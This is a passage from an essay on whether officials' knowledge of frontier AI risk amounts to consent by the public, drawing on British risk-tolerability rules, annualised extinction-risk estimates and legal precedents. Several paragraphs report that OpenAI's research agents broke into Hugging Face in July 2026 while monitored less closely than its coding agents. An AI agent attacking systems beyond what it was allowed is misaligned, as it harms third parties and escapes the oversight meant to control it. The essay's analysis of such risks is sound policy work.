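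The liberal reply is less convincing where officials already decide case by case. In China a company can't lawfully launch a public chatbot until officials have reviewed it, so a launch there reflects official approval, though mainly of the chatbot's content. The United States moved partway toward this in June 2026, when officials recalled two Anthropic models and then asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. Once developers know that officials examine models and sometimes stop them, a decision to let a particular model through begins to suggest consent, much as silence does after a chairman calls for objections.

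Even then, the approval would cover only what officials had examined. An American review that measures a model's hacking skill can't count as consent to the risk that the model will help someone make a pathogen. When a company uses a new model internally, there is usually no release date and no call for objections, so officials' silence can't mean they agreed.

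## How are other dangers treated that regulators knew about and allowed?

Governments have knowingly allowed other dangers before frontier AI, including nuclear power stations, passenger jets and new drugs. Regulators and courts have had to decide how much officials must know about a danger before others can rely on their permission.

### The British test of a tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces workplace safety law, and in the 1980s it also licensed nuclear power stations. After a public inquiry into one of them, Sizewell B, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE tell the public how much risk it considered tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide for general readers.

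HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk are willing to live with it for certain benefits, and "in the confidence that it is being properly controlled". They do more than allow it, because they also keep it under review and reduce it further when they can.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to other industries and set out what people expect in return for tolerating a risk. They expect the risk to be assessed properly, using the best scientific evidence, or the best scientific advice where evidence is lacking, and safety measures to be chosen accordingly. They also expect any remaining risk to be not unduly high and as low as reasonably practicable, with periodic checks that this is still true. HSE still relies on the framework and describes its principles as unchanged.

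Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. American and British testers have assessed many models, but not how companies use them internally. The risk also seems to have been higher than necessary in July 2026, when OpenAI's research agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was monitoring those agents much less closely than its coding agents. A British inspector would ask why a precaution that was practicable in one part of the company was missing from another.

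OpenAI's chief scientist doubts that today's safety methods can support the current pace of AI development for much longer. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

HSE regards a risk as intolerable if nobody can find a reasonable control measure that they are confident will work in practice. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine for this reason. It is a potent carcinogen that turns straight from a solid into a vapour, so it is very difficult to keep away from workers. The UN panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, which comes uncomfortably close to meeting HSE's criterion. A developer could fairly answer that the finding mainly concerns systems more autonomous than today's, and that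 ordinary monitoring would have caught most of the known incidents.

HSE's test suits a factory better than a technology, because a factory has a clear boundary, an owner whom HSE can prosecute and neighbours whom it can count. The framework is also meant for a regulator that can forbid an activity, and no British regulator has that power over a model trained in California.

### How the numbers compare

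HSE has also set rough limits on the yearly risk of death. The limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for other people whom society exposes to a risk for the general good. HSE regards a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Most industries stay far below the limits. In the late 1990s, for example, the average person in Britain had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance each year of dying from the use of gas.

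Comparing AI with these limits requires converting a multi-year forecast into an annual figure. If the chance over *n* years is *P*, and every year is equally dangerous, the annual chance is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). A 5% chance of human extinction over 30 years is therefore about 1 in 585 a year, about 17 times HSE's limit for the public.

The 5% comes from a respectable source, a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 30-year period has no such source. The survey question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, had no time limit. If the 5% covers a century, the annual risk falls to about 1 in 1,950, which is still five times the limit.

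*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, does date its forecasts. Between May and June 2026, it asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 1% chance of this by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These are the chances of a catastrophe, so one person's risk of dying also depends on how many people it kills. The table below uses the lowest and highest possible death tolls, and adds the extinction forecasts of superforecasters and AI specialists from the institute's 2022 tournament.

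| Estimate | If the catastrophe happens | Annual risk to one person | Multiple of HSE's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% over 30 years | Everyone dies | 1 in 585 | 17 |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress: 5% by 2050 | Everyone dies | 1 in 480 | 21 |
| The same | 10% of people die | 1 in 4,800 | 2 |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress: 1% by 2050 | Everyone dies | 1 in 2,400 | 4 |
| The same | 10% of people die | 1 in 24,000 | 0.4 |
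| AI specialists, 2022: 3% by 2100 | Everyone dies | 1 in 2,600 | 4 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.4% by 2100 | Everyone dies | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |

Most of the estimates are above the limit, but two are below it. The lower one assumes that progress is slow and AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, which is hard to reconcile with what models did in 2026. The other comes from the superforecasters, who badly underestimated AI's progress.

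All of these figures are contested judgements, not measured frequencies. An engineer can estimate how often a pressure valve fails by counting failed valves, but there is no similar record of human extinctions. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience much the same question, the median answer was between 40 and 60%, but these people had chosen to attend an event on the subject. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one insider's personal estimate in September 2026.

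The definition of "catastrophic" also matters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, even if nobody died.

The calculation is therefore useful for checking an official's own estimate of the risk, not for telling a minister that AI is 17 times too dangerous. The British limit for the public is an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, which adds up to about 0.3% over 30 years. An official who thinks the chance of extinction in that time is higher than 0.3% cannot call it tolerable by that standard, however uncertain the exact number is.

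HSE has a separate rule for accidents that kill many people at once, because society minds fifty deaths in one explosion more than fifty scattered ones. The rule, which HSE illustrates with a chemical site next to a housing estate, treats an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The 2026 survey also asked about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, roughly 1 in 26 a year. That is nearly 200 times HSE's limit, but the limit applies to a single site, whereas the experts were considering every use of AI in the world.

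HSE believes that society finds some risks unacceptable because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". HSE was not writing about AI, but human extinction would presumably be one of these risks.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 years of flight, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). At that time, no AI developer had explicitly set itself a comparable limit or accepted one from a government. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers mostly set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model becomes good enough at something dangerous. Many also measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. If each company measures its model against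 the others' latest ones, every model can add only a little risk while the total keeps growing.

### Companies that rely on the government's approval

American courts have often had to decide whether a company can use the government's approval of its actions as a defense. In two of the leading cases, the answer depended on what the company had told officials.

David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter pilot, crashed into the sea off Virginia in 1983. He survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury agreed, but the appeals court reversed the verdict because the company had built the helicopter to the government's specifications (Arnold & Porter, *Covering the Contractors*, 2017).

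In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court recognised the government contractor defence and set three conditions for it. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The Court explained that without the warning requirement, a manufacturer would have a reason to hide dangers, since disclosing them might lose it the contract and it would not be liable for staying silent.

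That reasoning applies almost word for word to a developer deciding what to tell the testers who might recall its model. The rest of *Boyle* helps developers even less. The court said that if an official had ordered standard helicopters by model number, the government would have had no particular interest in how the hatch opened, and the defence would fail. The Pentagon buys AI models in much the same way. No official specified how OpenAI should train the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A developer that built a model to detailed military specifications might qualify for the defence, but only for the features that officials had considered.

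The drug company Merck defended itself in court by citing a regulator's refusal rather than an approval. Its osteoporosis drug Fosamax went on sale in 1995 without a warning about an unusual kind of thigh fracture. In 2008 Merck asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let it mention such fractures on the label, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019). The agency allowed one addition but rejected a longer warning, which referred to "stress fractures". In 2011 it ordered Merck to add a warning. By then many patients had broken their legs, and more than 500 of them sued. Merck argued that the FDA would not have let it warn them.

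The Supreme Court held that Merck needed clear evidence that it had "fully informed the FDA" of the reasons for the warning and that the agency had then told the company it would not approve one, according to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*. The patients argued that Merck had made a serious problem sound routine by writing about stress fractures, which are usually minor, so a company can send a regulator a file without fully informing it.

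By that standard, a developer that relies on an official decision would have to show what it had disclosed to the official. OpenAI's public disclosures in July 2026 left out the warnings that its staff had missed, so any official decision based on those disclosures would be weak support for a defence like Merck's. The comparison is limited, because Merck could ask the FDA, which has to approve every new drug, while an American AI developer has nobody to ask for a binding ruling on whether its model is safe enough.

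### When the government pays or does nothing

The other two cases concern what officials' conduct proves. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, went to a mental health clinic, and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, paid for her treatment. She had a bad reaction to a drug the clinic prescribed, and in 2009 she died of a seizure, aged 17. Her parents discovered that hardly any of the staff had the proper licences. They sued the clinic's owner for defrauding the government, which had paid for qualified treatment.

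In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court considered whether the rules a company had broken were material, meaning whether they would have affected the government's decision to pay. The Court said that if the government pays a claim in full although it actually knows that the company broke a rule, this is very strong evidence that the rule is not material. If the Pentagon knows that an AI developer's agents have attacked other businesses and keeps paying the developer's invoices, the developer could use this ruling to argue that the attacks did not matter much to the Pentagon.

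But the judges in *Escobar* required actual knowledge. When the case returned to the appeals court in Boston, the court held that hearing allegations about a clinic is different from knowing that it broke the rules. A government that has heard that AI is dangerous in general has not even heard an allegation about a particular model. *Escobar* also treats payment only as evidence of what mattered to the government as a customer. A customer may keep paying because it has no other supplier, and most people at risk from a model are not party to the contract.

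Jeanne Sprietsma died in 1995 when she fell from a motorboat and the propeller hit her. Her husband sued Mercury Marine, the engine's maker, for selling it without a propeller guard. The company pointed out that the US Coast Guard had decided in 1990 not to require guards. An advisory committee had held hearings and advised against a rule, and the Coast Guard had concluded that the accident data did not justify one. The Coast Guard's decision was informed inaction by almost any standard, and far more careful than anything Congress has done about frontier AI.

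The Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not protect Mercury Marine from lawsuits under state law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled that the agency had found too little evidence to impose a rule on every boat in the country, not that it had decided boats should go without guards. States therefore remained free to hold a manufacturer liable. Developers who treat officials' decision not to regulate frontier AI as approval are making Mercury Marine's mistake, even if officials did examine the technology.

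Their better precedent is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda with no airbag and sued the company for not fitting one. She lost because the transport department had deliberately given carmakers a choice between airbags and other devices, so that it could introduce them gradually. The Trump administration could say that it has likewise chosen freedom for AI developers as a policy. But a presidential statement in favour of innovation has less legal force than the binding, reasoned regulation that the transport department had issued. *Sprietsma* and *Geier* also both concern whether federal policy displaces state law, and a court could decide that question in a developer's favour without finding that anybody had agreed to the danger.

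### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, after about five years of work. The agency had engineers who understood aircraft, test pilots who flew the plane, and the legal power to keep it on the ground, so its permission looked as informed as any regulator's.

Both crashes resulted largely from flight control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off, and made it about four times as powerful. The software relied on a single sensor on the outside of the plane. On both flights that sensor failed, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose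 down while the pilots tried to raise it.

According to the transport department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been changed to operate at low speeds. The engineers responsible for certification and the staff who decided on pilot training said they did not, and Boeing had not sent in certification documents describing the change. A court that pooled employees' knowledge, as in the Bank of New England case, might conclude that the FAA knew about the new MCAS, even though the people who needed to know did not.

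The FAA's training staff mattered most. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if its pilots needed simulator training, so it wanted to avoid that requirement. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the agency agreed, believing that the software worked only at high speed. In November he discovered that this was wrong and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither man corrected the FAA's mistake, and pilots flew the MAX without knowing that MCAS existed. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that the two men had deceived the FAA. Forkner, the only person prosecutors charged, said that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him.

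After the first crash, the FAA knew much more about the danger. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, apparently expecting the fix to arrive before the next accident. By most definitions this was informed tolerance by the regulator. But the passengers on the second plane to crash, which left Addis Ababa in March 2019, did not know about the estimate, which became public only at a congressional hearing that December.

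The officials who examine frontier AI models have fewer staff and weaker powers than the FAA, and they see each model for a few weeks instead of years. As with the MAX, knowledge stays with the developer's incident team or a government tester who does not make the decision. But the FAA could learn from a crash. It grounded the MAX after the second one, and the redesigned plane has been flying again since late 2020. This difference worries me most, because regulators could not learn this way from an AI accident that killed most people.

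The comparison with Boeing is unfair to AI developers in one respect. Boeing's engineers knew exactly what MCAS did at low speed and could have told the right people at the FAA in an email. AI companies, like regulators, don't know some of the most important facts about frontier models.

### Knowledge as a reason for blame

So far the company has relied on what officials knew. But under European human rights law, an official who knows of a deadly danger has a duty to act on it.

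In the early 1990s Maşallah Öneryıldız lived with his family in a slum beside a large municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. The residents had built their houses without permission, but officials let them stay and charged them council tax. In May 1991 experts reporting to a local court warned that methane was building up in the tip and could explode. The authorities then argued over who should act. On 28 April 1993 the tip exploded and buried the nearest houses under refuse. Thirty-nine people died, including nine of Öneryıldız's close relatives. A Turkish court later gave two mayors suspended fines worth less than €10 each.

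In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities knew, or ought to have known, that people living near a rubbish tip were in real and immediate danger, and had not taken the measures needed to protect them. The government objected that the residents had chosen to live there illegally. The judges answered that officials had tolerated the settlement for years and had never told the residents enough about the danger to judge it. They added that informing the residents would not have been enough unless the authorities had also acted.

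In the developers' argument, official knowledge of a risk makes it permissible, but in the Istanbul case that knowledge made the state responsible for the deaths. The court said states must have rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision for activities as dangerous as this one. By that standard, the British foreign secretary's statement in September 2026 that the AI company leaders are right to warn of disaster is awkward for the government, because victims' lawyers would probably quote it if a disaster came and Britain had done little to prevent it.

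The 1991 report, however, concerned a single rubbish tip that contained a known gas and stood a few metres from houses. There is no comparable report of a particular AI model being about to kill particular people, and the court does not require governments to do the impossible. It has sometimes ruled against governments over wider dangers. In 2024 it found that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, which threatens nearly everyone a little rather than specific people. But in that case it could rely on decades of broad scientific agreement, whereas scientists disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

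That court has no jurisdiction over the United States, but the United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also protects life. The UN committee that interprets the covenant says that states must guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private companies, even if nobody has died yet, and that this duty can extend to people abroad. A White House research plan from 2023 mentioned "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, so the government would have difficulty arguing that the danger was unforeseeable. However, the government rejects much of the committee's interpretation, and the committee cannot enforce it.

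Under American constitutional law, by contrast, an official who knows about a danger and allows it may escape liability. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had good reason to believe that a man was beating his young son, but they recorded their suspicions and left the boy with him. The father eventually beat the boy into a coma, causing permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the state had not violated the boy's constitutional rights, because the Constitution does not generally oblige governments to protect people from one another. Nobody took the state's inaction as permission for the abuse, and the father went to prison.

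### Does giving up information count as knowing?

The law sometimes treats people as knowing what they deliberately avoided learning. The French company SEB invented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought one locally that had no American patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked an American lawyer whether its fryer infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. He found none. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent.

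In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough.

The American government gave up a source of information in January 2025, when Trump revoked the duty to report on frontier models. To prove that this was wilful blindness, a critic would have to show that officials thought the reports very probably contained something alarming and ended them for that reason. The evidence suggests ordinary motives, such as a dislike of Biden's rules and a wish to spare the industry paperwork. A president who believes the warnings are a hoax also lacks the suspicion that wilful blindness requires. The administration has since sought information by demanding incident reports in October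 2026 and continuing to test models in private. Negligence is probably a fairer accusation, and after the Hugging Face breach, recklessness might be too.

Willful blindness is also hard to apply here because it is unclear which fact officials avoided learning. A court could in principle find that someone deliberately avoided learning about a patent, because the patent existed and could be found. Officials can't have avoided learning the true probability of an AI catastrophe in this way, since nobody can find it out. The doctrine would better fit a narrower case, such as an official who suspects that a company is hiding more incidents and tells his staff not to ask.

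Developers would gain little even if the charge succeeded. Courts treat wilfully blind people as knowing in order to hold them responsible, and a company could not use that legal fiction to prove that officials had weighed the risk and accepted it. In the fryer case, moreover, the uninformed person was the lawyer. Pentalpha paid for his opinion, withheld the one fact that would have changed it, and then cited his approval as evidence of good faith.

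## Can officials accept the risk for everyone exposed to it?

Even if the officials in charge of frontier AI had read and understood every test report and could have refused without penalty, the developers' argument would still depend on its last premise, that officials can consent for the people who bear the risk. Most of those people have never heard of CAISI and could not explain what a jailbreak is.

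In medicine, one person's knowledge can sometimes substitute for another's. A patient can appoint her sister to make decisions if she loses consciousness. The surgeon then explains the risks to the sister, and the operation can be lawful even though the patient knew nothing about it. But the patient chose her sister, and the surgeon has to ask the patient herself once she wakes up.

### MacLean's three models of consent

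In *Risk and Consent*, the philosopher Douglas MacLean (1982) argued that a centralized decision to impose a risk needs a justification, and that the consent of the people affected is the most promising one. He doubted that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency could settle how safe is safe enough. Since nobody can get actual consent from a large population, he looked for other kinds. His models are explicit, implied and hypothetical consent, each of which can justify more than the one before it and is more controversial.

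Explicit consent means that everyone exposed to a risk says yes to it. MacLean (2012), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, points out its importance in private life, where it distinguishes employment from servitude. Requiring it for public decisions would give every exposed person a veto. One refusal in a town of 20,000 would keep a chemical plant shut, and about 8 billion people could each veto frontier AI. The requirement would also rule out driving and every other activity that endangers strangers.

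Officials can instead infer consent from how people behave, much as economists use spending on seat belts and smoke detectors to calculate how much safety is worth to people. The main difficulty, which Sagoff (1982) describes in *On Markets for Risk*, is that people accept much greater risks when they choose them for themselves than when others impose them. The engineer Chauncey Starr had estimated in 1969 that the difference was roughly a thousandfold. The risks someone takes on a ski slope are therefore poor evidence of the risks she would accept from a company. For frontier AI there is hardly any behaviour to study, because nobody can pay extra to live in a world with a lower chance of extinction.

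Hypothetical consent depends on what a reasonable person would agree to, so it could in principle cover everyone alive. Well-informed officials would also be better placed to work out what a well-informed public would accept. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable, no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, people who would have agreed to frontier AI in 2023 might have refused after hearing about the Hugging Face breach.

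David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) defends hypothetical consent in some cases. Enoch distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the last word over one's life, from nonalienation, which is living in keeping with one's deepest commitments. An unconscious patient can't have the last word, but doctors can still respect her commitments by asking what she would have wanted. A conscious patient can have both, and a doctor who guesses her answer instead of asking her denies her the last word, even if the guess is right. Most people exposed to frontier AI are in the conscious patient's position.

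Even guessing would be hard, because Hinton and LeCun are both reasonable and well informed, and they would presumably give different answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats the criteria for acceptable risk as unsettled, and lists affected members of the public among those who should help settle them.

### What voters hand over

Elections come closer to actual consent because voters choose who decides, even though they can't approve every risk themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, most discussions start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin examined how representatives get the right to act for others and how the people they represent can punish them afterwards. She also described a long dispute about whether representatives should be delegates, who follow the voters' wishes, or trustees,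 who follow their own judgement of what is good for the voters.

American developers can make a fair case that Trump is acting as a delegate. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and he did. However, the platform criticized the order for hindering innovation and did not mention catastrophic risk. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Under the delegate model, officials' knowledge also matters very little. If voters gave their instructions without knowing the facts, a delegate who learns the facts later is still carrying out an uninformed instruction.

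Governments could have asked the public more directly. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares official consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and finds that fewer than 1% of people in each country took part.

The trustee model suits developers better, because a trustee is supposed to know more than the people he represents. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment". On this view, nobody has to understand reactor design to be represented by someone who does. Pitkin accepted that representatives need this independence, but she thought something had gone wrong if they persistently conflicted with the people they represented. Bristol's voters could see where Burke's judgment led on issues such as Irish trade and Catholic relief, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election when he saw he would lose.

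### The state as a fiduciary

In *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011), the legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent describes the state as a fiduciary of its people. A fiduciary, such as a child's guardian, holds power over other people's affairs and must use it for their benefit. In Fox-Decent's view, the state's authority does not come from its citizens' agreement, just as a guardian's does not come from the child's.

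Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, hold that everything a state does must be interpretable as done on behalf of everyone subject to its power. A fiduciary also has a duty of care, which requires her to clarify the problem, identify and weigh her options, and reach an objectively reasonable rationale that she is ready to explain. She may not put herself in a position where her interests conflict with her duty unless the beneficiaries agree, even if she acts in good faith. By that rule, an official who hopes for a job at the company whose model he is reviewing has a conflict, even if his review is honest.

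In *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016), Leib and Galoob argue that a true fiduciary must also give weight to the beneficiaries' interests for their own sake and look for new information about those interests. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that motives don't matter in law. A president who allows frontier AI to beat China might pass Criddle and Fox-Decent's test if he could show that the policy was reasonably designed to benefit Americans. Leib and Galoob would also ask whether he had given weight to the danger to Americans. Under both accounts, somebody must have weighed the danger, so officials with only generic knowledge of AI would struggle to show that they had taken proper care.

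### When an agent's knowledge counts as the principal's

Commercial law goes further and treats people as knowing what their representatives know. If a house buyer's lawyer discovers that a neighbour has a right of way across the garden, the buyer can't later plead ignorance, even if the lawyer forgot to mention it. The usual reason, given by the US Supreme Court in *The Distilled Spirits* (1870), is that an agent has a duty to tell the principal (the person he acts for) what he knows about the matter he is handling, and the law presumes he has done so. If officials are the public's agents, the public would count as knowing everything those officials know about frontier models.

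But the court made an exception for agents who can't lawfully pass on what they know. There is no reason to presume that such an agent told his principal, so the principal should not be bound by the agent's "secret and confidential information". This exception fits frontier AI well. An official would commit a crime by telling voters how a model scored on the NSA's classified benchmark, so there is little reason to presume that the official told them.

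An agent who exceeds his authority also can't bind the principal. In the 1940s a local committee working for a federal agency assured some Idaho farmers that their whole wheat crop was insurable. The agency's regulations excluded most of it because the farmers had reseeded the land, and after a drought they got nothing for that part. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. No American statute authorises anyone to accept a risk of catastrophe from AI on the public's behalf, so a developer that relies on an informal assurance from the Commerce Department takes much the same risk as the farmers did.

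Courts make a further exception for agents who act against their principals, because an agent who is stealing from his principal is not expected to report it. New York's highest court held in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010) that the exception applies only when the agent has totally abandoned the principal's interests. Officials who accept too much risk because they want their country to win have not totally abandoned its interests, though an official who sold his approval might have.

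Like the collective knowledge doctrine, the rule determines who bears a loss, not what anyone agreed to. Someone who dies in a catastrophe also can't sue anyone, whereas the house buyer can sue her lawyer.

### People in other countries

A global catastrophe would reach everyone in the world. About 96% of those people live outside the United States and had no part in choosing American officials, however well those officials represent Americans. The 77 million Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 make up less than 1% of those exposed.

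The Bletchley Declaration does not show that governments have accepted the risk for everyone exposed to it. By a rough count, three-fifths of the world's population lives in countries that supported the declaration. Some of those people, including everyone in China, could not have voted their national government out, and about three billion others live in countries that did not sign, such as Pakistan and Ethiopia. The larger problem is that some signatories, such as Kenya and Chile, can't stop a model that a company trains in California. Their governments have acknowledged the danger, but they aren't tolerating the model in the sense used here.

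A government can waive its country's rights. Pozen and Levinson (2026) note in *Disconsents* that most international law rests on the consent of states. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that validly consents to a given act by another state can't then complain that the act wronged it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. The declaration identifies no such act, but the signatures are evidence that many governments had warning.

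Aviation is an example of real agreement between states. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's safety certificates for aircraft that meet common minimum standards, so Kenya has expressly agreed to rely on some of what American inspectors know. Countries can also refuse a particular plane, as China did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the FAA. But a country cannot refuse its share of the risk from an AI model by banning the model within its borders.

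Nuclear power is closer to the AI case, because fallout crosses borders. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a nuclear station that their government had already built at Zwentendorf. They had no vote on the Czech station at Temelín, roughly 50 kilometres from their border. After long protests, the two governments agreed in 2000 on a fuller environmental assessment and an exchange of safety information. This gave Austrians some of the knowledge that Czech officials had, but no power to refuse the risk, and the reactors still run.

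Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, thinks foreigners are owed at least this much. He writes that people used to imagine a sovereign state as a large estate cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, but today it is more like a flat in a crowded tower. He argues in a summary for Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013) that states should give foreigners a voice in decisions that affect them, partly because this leads to better-informed decisions. A voice is less than a vote, but the people living downwind of the chemical plant don't even have a voice if the council never tells them what is in the log.

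The International Law Commission drafted rules for such cases in 2001. A country planning a hazardous activity would have to assess the danger, notify the states likely to be harmed, and send them the available technical information. The draft allows exceptions for national security and trade secrets, covers only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, and has never become a treaty. Still, it shows that international lawyers did not think it was enough for the country creating the risk to know about it.

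*The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (Fox-Decent and Criddle, 2009) extends the state's duties to noncitizens subject to its power. Those duties plainly cover a foreign student in California. It is less clear that someone in Lagos is subject to American power merely because an American company's model might harm her. If she is, the US government owes her the same care and explanation it owes a voter in Ohio. Otherwise, the theory gives American officials no authority to accept the risk for her.

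### People who don't exist yet

Future people can't vote or authorize anyone to represent them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, but the commissioner can only review and advise. Still, it would be odd to treat future people's lack of consent as a veto, since they can't consent to any dam, constitution or national debt either.

The idea of future people's consent is even harder to apply to extinction. If everyone dies, the people who would have lived later will never exist, so nobody's consent will have been missing. Philosophers disagree about how bad it is to prevent future lives, but preventing them is hard to describe as doing something to people without their permission. The objection that future people haven't consented is stronger for catastrophes with survivors. Someone born after a lasting loss of human control would have to live with it, and could fairly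 ask who had agreed to it.

Parents make choices for children who are too young to consent, but courts limit the dangers they can accept. In the 1990s, researchers in Baltimore compared methods of reducing lead paint in houses, partly by measuring the lead in the blood of small children who lived there. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court held that a parent can't consent to research that offers a child no medical benefit and carries more than a minimal risk. Developers could fairly object that parents accept larger risks when the child might benefit, and that future people stand to gain enormously from AI. But the benefit has to be the child's, so by analogy, advantages to today's shareholders or voters wouldn't count toward justifying risks to future people.

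Trusteeship makes better sense here than consent. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, notes that the International Court of Justice used that phrase when discussing fairness between generations in its 2025 opinion on climate change. A trustee can look after the interests of people who can't instruct her, and can take some risks for them. But trust law generally expects her to spread those risks across different investments, and officials can't do that when the risk is to humanity as a whole.

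### Judgements that voters can't see

Voters usually check a trustee afterwards, by looking at the results and deciding whether to keep him. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) treats the power to revoke consent as part of democratic legitimacy. But after a catastrophe there might be no election in which to revoke it, and it is too late for voters to withdraw their support once they have lost control of the future.

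So most of the checking has to happen beforehand, and voters need to know officials' reasons to do it. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as punishment from an older sense, in which representatives explain what they have done and why. Americans can't get that explanation of how their government judges frontier models while its testing framework is secret. If officials have decided that a 2% chance of catastrophe is acceptable, voters can't endorse or reject that judgement.

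Some secrecy is compatible with democracy. Voters don't see the plans for nuclear weapons and rely on legislators with security clearances to check them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1999 that officials may keep a secret if the public can openly debate whether to allow that kind of secret. The public might well agree to secret test questions, but it would have much less reason to agree to a secret limit on how much risk officials will accept.

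In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. When it revised the study in the mid-1960s for larger reactors, the estimate rose to as many as 45,000. The commission withheld the new figures until 1973, while utilities ordered dozens of reactors. Such an accident was very unlikely by either estimate, and the officials may have been right to go ahead. But they can't claim that the public had accepted the risk, because it had seen only the older, much lower estimate.

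Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, handled a remote global risk better. Some people feared that its new collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. In 2008, before the machine started, CERN published a safety review explaining that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Any competent physicist could check the argument, so outsiders didn't have to rely entirely on CERN. Governments could also publish their argument for accepting the risk from frontier AI, although no equally reassuring one exists.

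### Is it consent or authority?

A developer could answer that the same limits apply to technologies that most people accept. Governments license nuclear stations and airliners without the consent of foreigners and the unborn, and few people conclude that every such licence wrongs them. Banning a technology also affects people who weren't asked. If frontier AI would have found a cure for a disease, the patients who die of it did not consent to the ban. Somebody has to decide whether to allow the technology, and they can't get unanimous consent for either choice.

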